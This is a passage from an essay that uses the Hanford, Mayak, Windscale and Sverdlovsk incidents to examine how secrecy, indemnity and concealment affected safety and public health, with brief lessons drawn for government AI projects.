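Private companies ran Hanford for the government from the start. DuPont took a fee of one dollar above its costs, partly because critics had accused it of profiteering in the First World War. The government agreed to cover its losses and legal liabilities, and later gave General Electric similar protection. DuPont therefore earned nothing extra by delivering plutonium sooner, and would not have had to pay if the iodine made people ill. A normal company has a commercial reason to hurry and a financial reason to avoid lawsuits. Hanford's operators had neither, so they mainly followed the Army's schedule and their own engineers' standards.

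Thousands of people who had lived downwind sued the companies from 1990, and taxpayers paid the legal costs and settlements. The last cases ended in 2015.

Indemnity also gave the government its own reason to keep records closed. Mark Goodman, who studied deliberate releases for ACHRE, writes that the AEC's insurance branch gained a formal role in declassification to shield the agency and its officials from legal liability. In 1954 Parker warned that Hanford might have to close parts of the Columbia River to fishing because of contamination. Officials worried about public reaction and feared that contamination figures would reveal how much plutonium the plant made, and they published none for many years.

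### Temporary tanks

Wartime engineers built Hanford's first underground waste tanks with a single steel liner, as a stopgap until somebody found a permanent way to dispose of the waste. The AEC kept building single-shell tanks until 1964, long after the war ended. Hanford has 149 of them and 28 later tanks with two liners. The Washington State Department of Ecology's *Tank waste monitoring and closure* gives their design life as about 25 years.

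Nobody is sure how many tanks have leaked. Washington State lists at least 68 on its web page, but at least 57 in a leaflet its Department of Ecology published in March 2025. The Department of Energy estimated in 2024 that up to 60 single-shell tanks had leaked a total of about a million gallons, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2024). Three tanks are leaking now. T-101, the latest found to be leaking, may be losing as much as 200 gallons a year.

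The tanks still hold about 55 million gallons of waste containing 128 million curies, according to *Hanford Cleanup*, a May 2026 report to Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Crews finished emptying their 24th tank in the summer of 2026, Seattle DJC reported. A plant that seals the less radioactive part of the waste in glass finally started work in 2025. It treated 250,000 gallons in its first year, according to The Daily Chronicle, which is less than half of one per cent of the total, although the plant is speeding up. The Department of Energy also plans to mix some of the waste into a kind of concrete called grout, which GAO thinks could save up to $210 billion.

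The department expects cleaning up the whole site to cost between $364 billion and $589 billion and to last until 2086. It has spent $65 billion so far, according to Exchange Monitor. Even the lower estimate is roughly ten times the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money. Putting off the waste problem made sense when the government wanted a bomb within three years, but much less in the 1950s, when the AEC had time and money to do better. The AEC kept putting it off because another steel tank was always cheaper that year than a permanent solution.

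### Did the iodine make people ill?

Children up to five years old in three nearby counties received the highest doses. The Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center in Seattle carried out the Hanford Thyroid Disease Study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to find out whether the iodine had harmed people like them. The researchers used birth records to find people born between 1940 and 1946 to mothers who lived in seven counties of eastern Washington. In the 1990s they examined 3,440 of these people with ultrasound scans and blood tests, and asked families where the participants had lived and how much milk they had drunk as children. They used the answers in the dose reconstruction project's models to estimate each person's dose. The average dose to the thyroid was about 174 milligrays (a unit of absorbed radiation), but doses ranged from almost nothing to more than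 2,800.

CDC's *HTDS Guide* reports that each kind of thyroid disease was about equally common whatever people's estimated dose of Hanford's iodine, and that rates were generally in line with those in other populations. If the iodine had caused much thyroid disease, people with higher doses should have had more of it. CDC says these results don't prove that the radiation had no effect, but that any added risk is "probably too small to observe" with the best methods available.

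Critics had good reasons to distrust a stronger conclusion. The dose estimates depended partly on what parents could remember, almost 50 years later, about the milk their children drank. Such errors can hide a real effect by placing some people with high doses among those with low ones. Only about 20 participants had thyroid cancer, too few to rule out a modest increase. A National Research Council committee that reviewed a draft of the study in 1999 praised the design but thought the draft understated the uncertainty and presented the negative result too confidently.

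Many people who lived near Hanford never accepted the result. In 1994 Tom Bailie, a local farmer, showed ACHRE a map of what he called a "death mile", where he said every family had suffered from thyroid problems, cancer or disabilities in their children. The study makes an epidemic on that scale across the region very unlikely, but it can't show what caused any one family's illness. ACHRE had predicted that people like Bailie wouldn't believe any federally funded study, however sound, because the government had hidden the releases for so long.

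The study's result is no excuse for the managers either. When they released the iodine, they didn't know how it reached children, so they couldn't have known that the harm would be too small to detect.

### Rivals, quotas or habit

Fear of a rival explains the Green Run, which the Air Force wanted because of the Soviet bomb, but not the rest of the iodine Hanford released. From 1948 until the last separate estimate in the early 1970s, through the tensest years of the arms race, the plant released about 55,000 curies. It had released more than that in October 1945 alone, when no other country had a bomb. By the 1950s the plant had filters and routinely let fuel cool for months, so its managers could make far more plutonium without returning to the earlier release levels.

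Military demand better explains the hurry in the summer of 1945, when the Army wanted bombs to use against Japan. Afterwards the Army still wanted plutonium for a stockpile, but it wasn't desperate. In March 1946 it shut down one of Hanford's three reactors for more than two years. The graphite inside the reactors was swelling, and the Army wanted to keep one in good condition in case the others failed. It accepted this loss to protect its equipment, but a few months earlier it had not made a one-time delay of nine weeks that would have kept most of the iodine away from the neighbours.

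The radioactive releases after the war were therefore probably due mostly to habit, and partly to ignorance. The separation plants kept to their wartime routine for about four months after Japan surrendered. The managers underestimated the danger, and the farmers who might have objected didn't know about the releases.

Aschenbrenner expects a merged AGI project to use part of its lead for caution. The United States turned out to have a four-year lead over the Soviet Union, and Groves thought it might be closer to 20 years. Hanford used some of that time to let its fuel cool for longer, but took from September 1945 to December 1947 to extend the cooling period by nine weeks.

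## Did secrecy stop people learning from accidents? Mayak and Windscale in 1957

Secrecy kept Hanford's neighbours from pressing its managers to take more care. Critics of secret programmes also expect it to stop people at one plant from learning anything from an accident at another. Two accidents in the autumn of 1957 help to test this. On 29 September a waste tank exploded at Mayak. On 10 October workers found a reactor on fire at Windscale, a British plutonium plant on the coast of Cumberland, in north-west England. Both governments had built their plants in a hurry to get a bomb of their own. The Soviet government hid its accident for almost 32 years. The British government couldn't hide a fire that was contaminating milk, but it kept the main report on the cause secret for 30 years.

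### A small river

Some 70,000 prisoners from 12 labour camps worked on Mayak, which Soviet builders started in November 1945, according to *Radioactive Contamination at Chelyabinsk-65, Russia* (Cochran, Norris and Suokko, 1993). The builders seem to have copied much of the design of the American plant at Hanford, but Hanford stood on the Columbia, one of the largest rivers in North America. *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster* (Soran and Stillman, 1982) gives the Columbia's flow at Hanford as about 121,000 cubic feet per second, and that of the Techa, Mayak's river, as between 95 and 130.

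Mayak's managers poured liquid waste into the Techa. *Dose estimates and their uncertainties for use in epidemiological studies* (Shishkina, Napier and colleagues, 2023) puts the total between 1949 and 1959 at about 10¹⁷ becquerels, or 2.7 million curies, which is more than the wind carried away from the 1957 explosion. Nobody warned the roughly 28,000 people who lived in 38 villages along the next 237 kilometres of the river. Many of them drank from it because wells were scarce and the well water tasted worse. They also fished and bathed in it, and used it for their cattle and vegetable gardens.

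In the summer of 1951, surveyors measured 5 roentgens an hour at spots on the riverbank at Metlino, a village of 1,200 people 7 kilometres below the outfall. Anyone standing there would have received today's annual dose limit for the public in little more than a minute. That September the managers began sending the waste to Lake Karachay, a small lake with no outlet, and builders dammed the upper Techa to trap the waste already in it. The authorities moved about 7,500 people away from the river, starting in 1953 and continuing over the following years. Cochran and colleagues give the average dose at Metlino as 140 rem, about 1,400 times today's annual limit.

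### How the tank exploded

Mayak's chemists extracted plutonium by a method that left up to 100 grams of sodium nitrate and 80 grams of sodium acetate in each litre of waste. Acetate burns, and nitrate supplies oxygen, as it does in gunpowder. The mixture can't burn while dissolved in plenty of water, but it can explode if it dries out and gets hot.

From 1953 workers stored this waste in about 20 steel tanks, each holding 300 cubic metres, in a buried concrete trench, where cooling water flowed around every tank to carry off the heat of radioactive decay. The arrangement failed in stages:

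1. Some of the instruments that monitored the tanks broke. The radiation in the trench was too strong for anyone to go in and repair them.
2. Water evaporated from the waste, and the lighter tanks began to float. As they rose, they broke the seals on their pipes, and waste leaked into the cooling water.
3. The plant couldn't clean the contaminated cooling water fast enough, so the operators stopped cooling the tanks continuously and did it only at intervals.
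4. Cooling failed altogether in tank 14, which had no working instruments. The water in it evaporated, leaving a crust of nitrate and acetate salts.
5. At 4.20 pm on 29 September, with the salts at about 350°C, the crust exploded with the force of 70 to 100 tonnes of TNT. The blast threw the tank's concrete lid 25 metres.

The explosion was chemical, not nuclear. *Experience in Eliminating the Consequences of the 1957 Accident* (Batorshin and Mokrov, 2013), an account by the company that now runs Mayak, reports that simulated waste later ignited in a laboratory at 340°C. Secrecy didn't directly cause any of these failures. The operators knew they could no longer monitor some of the tanks but kept using them.

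The tank held about 20 million curies. Roughly 90 per cent fell within 5 kilometres, and the wind carried the remaining 2 million curies north-east in a plume a kilometre high. The plume contaminated about 23,000 square kilometres, home to 270,000 people, with more than a tenth of a curie of strontium-90 per square kilometre. Strontium-90 takes 29 years to lose half its radioactivity, and it collects in bone because the body treats it like calcium. Officials eventually decided that nobody should live where there were more than 2 curies per square kilometre, an area of about 1,000 square kilometres.

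Mayak's staff were measuring the fallout on the night of the explosion, but the 1,100 people in the three nearest villages didn't leave for 7 to 14 days. Another 2,280 people left after about eight months, and 8,300 more after 11 to 22 months. By then the last group had received almost all the radiation they would ever get, so giving up their homes did very little to protect them.

Batorshin and Mokrov count 12,763 people evacuated in all. Cochran and colleagues report that people in the second wave ate contaminated food without restriction for three to six months, so it is hard to defend Batorshin and Mokrov's description of the evacuation as prompt. Officials set no limit for strontium in food until May 1958, and the only laboratory in two provinces that could test for it belonged to Mayak.

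The regional press suggested that the violet light in the sky after the explosion was polar lights appearing unusually far south, according to the Environment & Society Portal. Farmers had to slaughter their animals and bury their crops without an official explanation. The plant's own employees got more attention. Managers spent 11 million roubles persuading people in the closed city that they were safe, and guards turned contaminated vehicles away at its gates, according to *The Kyshtym Explosion* on Seventeen Moments in Soviet History.

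### Dust from Lake Karachay

Mayak's managers knew what had happened to tank 14, but they kept putting waste into Lake Karachay, which was open to the air. By 1990 the lake held 120 million curies, six times as much as the tank had held. An hour on the shore near the outfall was enough to give a person a lethal dose.

In 1967 a hot summer followed a dry winter, and the edges of the lake dried out. Wind carried about 600 curies of radioactive dust over 63 villages with 41,500 inhabitants, some of whom had already been under the plume in 1957. Some popular accounts put the release at 5 million curies. That would average almost 2,000 curies per square kilometre over the affected area, but strontium contamination reached only about 10 curies per square kilometre even on the plant's own site.

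Work to fill in the lake began that year and took until 2015. Workers sank hollow concrete blocks to hold the sediment down, then covered them with rock and soil. The plant was still adding liquid waste in 1992, partly to keep the lake bed wet. Secrecy can't explain why people who knew about both accidents took so long, though they had fewer reasons to hurry when nobody outside could complain.

### Counting the deaths

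Soviet doctors began examining the exposed villagers in the 1950s and kept their results secret. Since the 1990s Russian and American researchers have used the doctors' records to study two groups. The Techa River cohort consists of people born before 1950 who lived in the riverside villages at some time between 1950 and 1960. The East Urals cohort comes from 33 villages in the path of the 1957 plume.

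The researchers estimate each person's dose from where that person lived and when, using measurements of soil, water, food and the strontium in villagers' bones. They then compare death rates at higher and lower doses within the cohort. This works better than comparing the villagers with outsiders, who may have smoked more or had better doctors.

*Mortality and Cancer Incidence in the Techa River and 1957 Accident Cohorts* (Preston, 2024) combines the two groups. Of the 47,950 people, whose average dose was 37 milligrays, 3,783 died of solid cancers (cancers other than those of the blood and lymph). The death rate from these cancers rose by about 6 per cent for every 100 milligrays. *Stochastic Effects of Environmental Radiation Exposure in Population Living Near the Mayak* (Krestinina, 2024) gives 5.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 9.2.

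A rough calculation turns this into deaths:

excess share ≈ 0.06 × (37 ÷ 100) ≈ 2.2 per cent, or about 80 of the 3,783 deaths

Separate estimates attribute a similar share of solid cancer deaths to radiation in the two cohorts. *Solid cancer mortality in the Techa River cohort (1950-2007)* attributes about 50 of 2,303 deaths to radiation, and the estimate for the East Urals villages up to 2006 is 26 of 1,039. Preston finds that risk rises with dose in both groups, but the estimate for people exposed only in the East Urals is imprecise, with the increase in risk per 100 milligrays ranging from about 4 to 57 per cent.

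The effect is stronger for leukaemia because strontium in bone irradiates the marrow. Krestinina reports 86 deaths from the types of leukaemia that radiation is thought to cause, an average marrow dose of 278 milligrays, and a 22 per cent increase in risk per 100 milligrays. On those figures, radiation caused a little under 40 per cent of the deaths, or about 33. *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* describes an older analysis of 50 deaths, which also attributed 40 per cent to radiation.

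That makes roughly 110 deaths from cancer and leukaemia. The true number is probably higher, because a third of the combined cohort moved away or dropped out of the records, and the estimate leaves out Mayak's workers. Some of the people who cleaned up after the explosion received between 0.6 and 1.2 sieverts, when the limit for workers was 0.15 a year.

### Nineteen years of rumour

In April 1958 a Copenhagen newspaper, citing diplomatic sources, reported a "catastrophic accident" in Soviet nuclear tests. An Austrian paper described an accident at a Soviet atomic plant the following year. Nothing came of either report. In November 1976, Zhores Medvedev mentioned in the British magazine *New Scientist* that buried nuclear waste had exploded in the Urals and killed hundreds of people. Sir John Hill, chairman of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, which had been running Windscale when it caught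 fire, dismissed the story as rubbish.

Lev Tumerman, a Soviet scientist who had emigrated to Israel, supported Medvedev's account. In 1960 he had driven through an area where a road sign told drivers not to stop for the next 20 or 30 kilometres, and where only the chimneys of houses were left standing. Medvedev then found evidence in Soviet scientific journals, where ecologists had published papers on how radioactive material moved through lakes, plants and animals, but had not said where they worked. He identified the region from the species they listed. In 1979 the Oak Ridge National Laboratory went through more than 150 such papers and agreed that a large part of the southern Urals was contaminated.

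In 1982 Soran and Stillman, who worked at Los Alamos and wrote their report for the US Department of Energy, were still in "complete disagreement" with the idea that a waste accident was responsible for the dead landscape. They blamed leaking reactors, acid rain and careless waste disposal. They were right about the river, and they also suggested, as one speculation among several, that waste containing ammonium nitrate and a flammable solvent might have dried out in a pond and exploded, which is close to what had happened in tank 14.

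It is less clear what the CIA knew. Rabl (2012) writes in *The Nuclear Disaster of Kyshtym 1957* that the agency had known about the disaster long before Medvedev's article. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*, a secret CIA file released in 1977 quoted Soviet sources who said hundreds had died. So the agency had reports of an accident and kept them to itself. But "known" may be too strong, because the hundreds of immediate deaths were probably a rumour, and experts at an American weapons laboratory still doubted the explosion five years after the file was released. Critics have suggested that American officials stayed quiet to protect their own nuclear industry, which is possible but is inferred from their silence.

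The Soviet government admitted the explosion on 16 June 1989 and sent a technical report to the International Atomic Energy Agency the next month, according to the Japanese nuclear encyclopaedia ATOMICA (1998).

### What the silence cost

Concealment exposed people to radiation they could have avoided. Families drank from the Techa River for years, and after 1957 villagers kept cutting hay and grazing animals in parts of the closed zone, partly because no official had told them it was contaminated.

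Nobody can say how many deaths a warning would have prevented. Contamination caused the 110 or so deaths in the cohorts, and the failure to warn people can account for only some of them. That failure probably did the most harm on the Techa, where a warning in 1949, together with clean wells, would have kept a lot of strontium out of people's bones. A warning after the explosion would have done less to prevent solid cancers. In the East Urals cohort, 83 per cent of the average dose to the stomach came from radiation outside the body, which people could escape only by leaving. Officials delayed the evacuations partly because they had nowhere to house people.

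No Western waste tank is known to have exploded as tank 14 did, but the concealment left Western engineers without evidence they could have used for three decades. In June 1990, a year after the Soviet admission, Donald Wodrich of the company running Hanford visited Mayak with an American delegation. He reported to a US nuclear safety committee that October, and in November Congress ordered a search for Hanford tanks that might burst from rising heat or pressure. Hanford already had safety worries of its own, so the visit wasn't the only reason for the order. Disclosure also didn't prevent another tank explosion in Russia, in April 1993, when nitric acid reacted with organic material at Tomsk-7, another plutonium complex.

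Secrecy held back medicine more. Much of what doctors know about radiation and cancer comes from survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, who received their doses in an instant. Many experts expected the same dose to do much less harm if it was spread over years. The Urals villagers are among the few large groups whose health can test this, and Krestinina finds their risk per unit of dose about the same as the Japanese survivors'. Soviet doctors reached their first general conclusions about the 1957 accident in 1975 but couldn't publish them openly until 1990, so until then the people setting radiation limits in other countries had to do without them. *Radiation studies in the Southern Urals* (Rühm, Wojcik and Friedl, 2025) describes the three decades of joint research that followed, until the United States withdrew its support after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

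### Windscale: learning around an American law

Britain had sent scientists to the Manhattan Project, but the McMahon Act of 1946 stopped American officials from sharing nuclear secrets even with allies. The British designed their own plutonium reactors, called piles, and started the first in October 1950. Fans blew air through a huge block of graphite that held the uranium fuel, then out through a chimney about 400 feet high.

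Neutrons knock carbon atoms in graphite out of place. The displaced atoms hold extra energy, called Wigner energy, which they release as heat when they fall back. The Americans had years of experience with damaged graphite at Hanford, but the British had access to little of it. In 1952 one of the piles heated up unexpectedly while it was shut down. After that, the operators periodically released the energy by warming the graphite until the atoms began to fall back into place. More American data might have helped them, but Hanford cooled its reactors with water, so the data wouldn't have settled every question about an air-cooled pile.

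On 7 October 1957 the operators began the ninth of these releases in Pile No. 1. They had no proper manual for the procedure, and their temperature sensors weren't in the hottest parts of the graphite. The next morning the readings seemed to show the pile cooling too early, so they heated it again. Fuel caught fire, and the cooling air fed the flames. Staff discovered the fire on 10 October, when they looked into the pile and saw glowing metal. Carbon dioxide didn't put it out. On the 11th they pumped in water, which might have caused an explosion, and then shut off the air, and the fire went out.

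As at Mayak, the pressure to hurry came from the state, and Windscale had no commercial competitor. The British government wanted a hydrogen bomb before an international test ban could prevent one, and engineers had loaded the pile with extra materials to make the bomb's ingredients.

The filters at the top of Windscale's chimneys limited the damage from the fire. John Cockcroft, who ran the atomic research laboratory at Harwell, had demanded them after hearing, despite the secrecy, about radioactive particles near an American reactor at Oak Ridge. He had probably misunderstood the news, because the particles apparently came from a chemical plant instead. Builders had already started on the chimneys, so the filters had to go at the top, and people called them "Cockcroft's Follies". In the fire they caught much of the radioactive dust, which protected a good part of northern England, though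 they did little to stop the iodine. Officials put the release of iodine-131 at 20,000 curies, and later estimates come to nearly 50,000.

Nobody had set a limit for iodine in milk. Scientists worked one out in about a day, and on 12 October officials stopped deliveries from nearby farms. The ban soon covered about 200 square miles and lasted until late November in the worst places. Soviet officials took seven months to set a limit for strontium. The British had the easier problem, because iodine-131 decays much faster than strontium, but they had to explain to hundreds of farmers why their milk had to be poured away.

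### The Penney report

The Atomic Energy Authority asked Sir William Penney, who led the design of Britain's bombs, to find the cause. Two of the other three members of his board were university professors. The board interviewed staff at Windscale and reported before the end of October. It blamed the second heating and criticised the instruments, the lack of instructions and the way the Authority divided responsibility.

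Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, was trying to persuade President Eisenhower to get the McMahon Act changed, the American secrecy law that had kept information from British engineers. He feared the report would make Congress doubt whether Britain could be trusted with American secrets, so he suppressed it. In November he published a shorter account that partly blamed the operators' errors of judgement. Congress relaxed the law in 1958. The full report came out in January 1988, only 17 months before the Soviet Union admitted what had happened at Mayak.

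The withheld report did less harm than the silence about Mayak, because so much else was public:

| Who needed to know | Mayak | Windscale |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | Orders to destroy food, without a reason | A milk ban, with the reason and compensation |
| The wider public | Official admission in 1989 | News of the fire within days; the full report in 1988 |
| The plant's operators | An internal investigation | The Penney report and further official reviews |
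| Foreign experts | Rumours, then Medvedev's work from 1976 | A government paper in 1957; survey data at a UN conference in 1958 |
| Regulators | Nobody independent of the atomic ministry | A new inspectorate from 1960 |

Even the partial secrecy at Windscale distorted what people learned. In 1983, when Britain's radiation protection board estimated the number of cancers from the accident, it left out polonium-210, which the pile had been making for bomb triggers. The board had to raise its estimate after a critic noticed the omission. Later calculations put the toll at about 100 deaths, though studies of the people exposed haven't detected an increase.

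Another set of reviews, led by the industrialist Sir Alexander Fleck, led to the most lasting reform. They found the Authority badly short of experienced staff and recommended stronger, separate safety checks. In 1959 Parliament required nuclear reactors to have a licence, and the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate began work the next year. It regulated the new nuclear power stations, which belonged to state electricity boards, so public ownership did not rule out outside review.

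But the Act exempted the Atomic Energy Authority, which ran Windscale. Although the fire there had led to the creation of the inspectors' jobs, they had no authority over the plant until a new state company took it over in 1971. A government could easily do the same with AI by licensing companies and exempting its own project. The board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would prevent this, because it could forbid the government's own training runs.

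## What concealment did after the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak

By the time Soviet officials evacuated the last villagers from Mayak's fallout, moving could no longer help them much. Officials have more time to act after an anthrax leak, because people who inhale anthrax usually stay healthy for days or weeks, and antibiotics taken during that time can prevent the disease. When anthrax escaped from the army's plant in Sverdlovsk in April 1979, a prompt warning could have saved many of the victims, so the leak is a good test of how much harm concealment does.

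### The plant and the missing filter

The Soviet army opened a laboratory at Compound 19 in 1949, when the site was well outside Sverdlovsk. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, by scientists who worked on the case, describes how the city had grown around the base by the mid-1960s. The Ministry of Defence upgraded the plant anyway, to make anthrax by the ton. Workers made the bacteria form spores, the dormant form in which anthrax can survive for decades, and added chemicals to stop the spores clumping before the final drying and grinding. The exhaust from each dryer passed through a series of filters.

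The usual explanation for the leak, that somebody removed a filter and nobody replaced it, is second-hand. Ken Alibek, who gave this account, worked for Biopreparat and not at the plant. The Scientific American account relies partly on people whose colleagues had been inside the plant. In it, the day crew took out two filters on 2 April to check them, and later claimed to have warned the operations centre. The night crew didn't get the message and started the dryer. Another filter clogged and burst. A worker noticed the change in pressure immediately, but the process took three hours to shut down.

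*Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler version with a single clogged filter. It adds that workers had already complained about spores in the air, clogged filters and neglected maintenance. A missing filter is a plausible cause, but a release during the night shift is hard to reconcile with the evidence from the victims, which points to daytime. Russia has never let a foreigner inside the base to check.

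### How many died

The first victims fell ill on 4 April. Victims typically had a fever, a cough and trouble breathing, and those who died lived an average of three days after their first symptoms.

*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) gives the most careful count of the victims. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist, took a team to the city in 1992 and again in 1993. Local medical officials told them that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital and public health records. So the team started from a list of 68 dead that the Russian government was using to compensate families, and compared it with gravestones, hospital lists, pathologists' notes and interviews with relatives. They dropped three people whose tissue didn't support a diagnosis of anthrax and added an unidentified man, which left 66 deaths. They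 also traced 11 survivors.

Other estimates of the death toll vary widely. Soviet doctors reported 64 deaths among 96 cases in 1988, while the émigré magazine that broke the story had estimated about a thousand deaths. Chas Bartolome (2022) gives a range of 64 to 300. A toll near a thousand is very unlikely, because 46 of the 48 deaths on the hospital lists the team found were also on the compensation list. But the compensation list came from KGB records, and the team didn't interview anyone in Compound 19, so it may have missed some deaths on the base.

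### One day's wind

Meselson's team had both a home and a work address for 66 of the 77 patients, and used these to work out where each had been in the daytime. They placed most people at work, and placed pensioners and others who didn't go out during the day at home. This put 57 of the 66 in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three of the other nine lived in the strip.

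Five army reservists among the victims helped to date the leak. They lived and worked elsewhere but had attended classes at Compound 32, a neighbouring base, in the first week of April. The classes began on the morning of Monday 2 April, and the men went home each evening, so they had probably breathed in the spores during the day. Records from the city's airport showed that the wind blew along the strip from 4 am to 7 pm that Monday, but hardly ever again that month.

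Anthrax also killed livestock in six villages along an extension of the same line, the farthest 50 kilometres from the plant. Sheep began dying there on 5 April.

Autopsies showed that the victims had inhaled the anthrax. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, still had notes and tissue samples despite the KGB's confiscations. With two colleagues, they described 42 of the dead in *Pathology of inhalational anthrax in 42 cases from the Sverdlovsk outbreak* (1993). They consistently found bleeding and dead tissue in the lymph nodes that drain the lungs. Only nine of the 42 had inflamed lymph nodes around the intestines, where anthrax from meat would be expected to do its early damage.

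### How little escaped

The team estimated the size of the release from a ceramics factory 2.8 kilometres downwind, where about 2 per cent of the workers in one large building died. One of their calculations assumed that 8,000 spores would kill half the people who inhaled them, and that people vary greatly in how easily they are infected. On the statistical curve they used, the dose that kills 2 per cent is much lower:

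8,000 ÷ 10^(2.05 ÷ 0.7) ≈ 9 spores

Here 2.05 is the number of standard deviations between 2 per cent and the middle of the curve, and 0.7 is the curve's slope for each tenfold change in dose. A model of the cloud's spread implied that about 4 billion spores, weighing a few milligrams, had escaped. Other assumptions about the lethal dose gave 150 times as many spores, weighing nearly a gram.

American intelligence analysts thought pounds of anthrax must have escaped. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) reports that William Patrick, a veteran of the American biological weapons programme, said he and other experts "hooted" at the lower estimate. The amount mattered politically because a gram could have come from the defensive research that the Biological Weapons Convention allows.

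Later studies disagree about the dose. CISAC, a research centre at Stanford University, reports that its physicist Dean Wilkening put the typical dose at 1 to 10 spores. In *Quantitative Models of the Dose-Response and Time Course of Inhalational Anthrax* (2013), Toth, Gundlapalli and colleagues estimate that a dose of about 160 spores infects 1 per cent of people, which would mean that the factory workers inhaled a few hundred each. Both studies find that low doses take longer to make people ill, typically about 10 to 12 days.

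### An ordinary strain

Western analysts suspected that Soviet scientists had altered the bacteria to make them deadlier. Sahl, Pearson and colleagues disproved this 37 years after the leak, in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* (2016), by sequencing DNA from the preserved tissue of two victims. Only 1.2 per cent of the data matched the anthrax bacterium, but that was enough to cover 99 per cent of a reference genome. They found no sign of genetic engineering and none of the mutations they looked for that make anthrax resistant to antibiotics. The strain closely resembled natural ones, so its makers had apparently found a lethal strain in nature and changed it as little as possible.

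The study doesn't rule out a mixture of strains, because earlier tests on other victims had found signs of a mixture. Dhawan and colleagues suggest that the low doses point to a weaponised strain. But if a small dose infects only one or two people in a hundred, the strain doesn't have to be unusually potent.

### The tainted-meat story

According to Scientific American, the commander of Compound 19 reported the leak to the Ministry of Defence in Moscow, which told him to keep quiet, but Dhawan and colleagues write that nobody informed the ministry. Either way, newspapers and posters warned the public against uninspected meat and sick animals, and officials at highway checkpoints confiscated and burned meat coming from the south.

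*The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, 1988) reproduces a leaflet from 18 April. The leaflet mentions that anthrax can affect the lungs, but nearly all its advice concerns animals and animal products. In 1980 a Soviet legal journal reported that a court had sentenced two people for selling meat from sick animals. They may have done so, since the leak also infected livestock, but the case helped shift the blame for the army's accident onto private traders.

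Some of the official response made little sense if the problem was meat. In the district where most victims lived, fire brigades washed trees and building exteriors, and workers asphalted unpaved streets. The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'* (2020) claims that the washing stirred up spores and infected more people. Meselson and colleagues think that few if any people inhaled anthrax this way, because settled spores don't easily become airborne again and because new fatal cases declined steadily each week.

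### The Americans who believed it

Meselson had once accepted the Soviet explanation. In 1980 the CIA asked him to examine its evidence, and he doubted that an airborne leak was responsible. In 1986 he met four Soviet doctors who had worked on the outbreak. In April 1988 two of them and a colleague presented the official account in the United States to more than 200 scientists and arms control specialists. They blamed contaminated bone meal in animal feed, followed by illegal meat sales. Meselson wrote that the account was "plausible and consistent" with what experts knew about anthrax, and he defended it before a Senate committee in 1989.

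He had reasons for this. An American professor who worked in Sverdlovsk from mid-April to mid-May 1979 had noticed nothing. The US government's charge that Soviet allies had used a poison called "yellow rain" in South-East Asia had been discredited. The Soviet doctors showed genuine autopsy photographs of intestinal bleeding and said they had found no evidence of inhaled anthrax. The 1993 pathology study did find bleeding in the digestive tract in 39 of the 42 victims, but the infection had reached the digestive tract through the blood.

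American intelligence correctly identified the airborne leak but got much else wrong. Analysts believed that there had been an explosion and that soldiers had handled almost all of the response. They also thought the deaths had continued for too long to come from one cloud, so they attributed a second wave to contaminated meat.

Meselson kept asking to visit Sverdlovsk, and when he was allowed to, he published the evidence against his earlier view. But for several years before that, the Soviet government had the support of a respected independent scientist who had seen only what its doctors chose to show him. Outside review of any secret project can fail in the same way if the reviewers can't choose what to inspect.

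### Admission and denial

Boris Yeltsin was the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. In February 1992, as Russia's president, he told President George Bush that the American accusations were correct. That May a newspaper quoted him as saying that the KGB had admitted "our military developments were the cause". The official admission took 13 years, compared with almost 32 for the Mayak explosion. Yeltsin also promised pensions to the victims' families, but Wampler and Blanton wrote in 2001 that the survivors had apparently never received the promised increases.

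The Ministry of Defence continued to deny the leak. In 1998 one of its generals, Valentin Yevstigneyev, said that the base had kept only a few ampoules of anthrax for testing vaccines, and that his own computer analysis had favoured sabotage as the explanation. He also asked how people could have fallen ill 50 kilometres away when nobody on the base did. But the compensation list includes five people who lived in Compound 19, and residents of the village 50 kilometres away told Meselson's team that only animals had fallen ill there. Since Vladimir Putin came to power, Russian leaders have denied that the Soviet Union ever had an offensive biological weapons programme.

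### Deaths that a warning could have prevented

The cover-up didn't stop local doctors from treating patients for anthrax. Laboratory tests confirmed the disease on 11 April, a week after the first patients fell ill. The next day the city began sending most suspected cases to one hospital, which set aside an intensive care unit for them. Doctors there used penicillin and other antibiotics, anti-anthrax globulin (antibodies against the disease) and artificial respiration. The false story probably didn't lead them to use the wrong drugs, because they knew they were treating anthrax and the strain had no known resistance to penicillin.

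But the diagnosis came too late for many people. According to the Soviet doctors' figures, hospitals had admitted 54 of the 96 patients by the end of 11 April. The case list that Meselson and colleagues published shows at least 21 deaths by then.

Because of the meat story, preventive treatment also went to the wrong people. Health teams gave the antibiotic tetracycline to patients' households, which was reasonable if the family had shared infected meat. But the people who most needed it had lived or worked downwind on 2 April. Of the 66 people who died, at least 27 first felt ill on 12 April or later, after the laboratory had confirmed anthrax. A long enough course of antibiotics could probably have saved most of those 27.

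From mid-April, clinics also offered a vaccine to healthy adults aged 18 to 55 in the worst-hit district. About 80 per cent of the 59,000 eligible people had at least one dose. The vaccine reached many of the people who had breathed in the spores, but only about two weeks after they were exposed, and immunity takes time to develop.

A warning on the day of the leak could have saved many more lives. In Wilkening's best model of an anthrax attack on Washington, antibiotics given by the third day would save 90 per cent of exposed people. At that rate, about 59 of the 66 people who died at Sverdlovsk would have lived. This is optimistic, because health workers would have had to find and treat about 7,000 residents, as well as factory workers and people on the two bases, possibly for 60 days. Even so, at least a third of the victims probably died because officials stayed silent.

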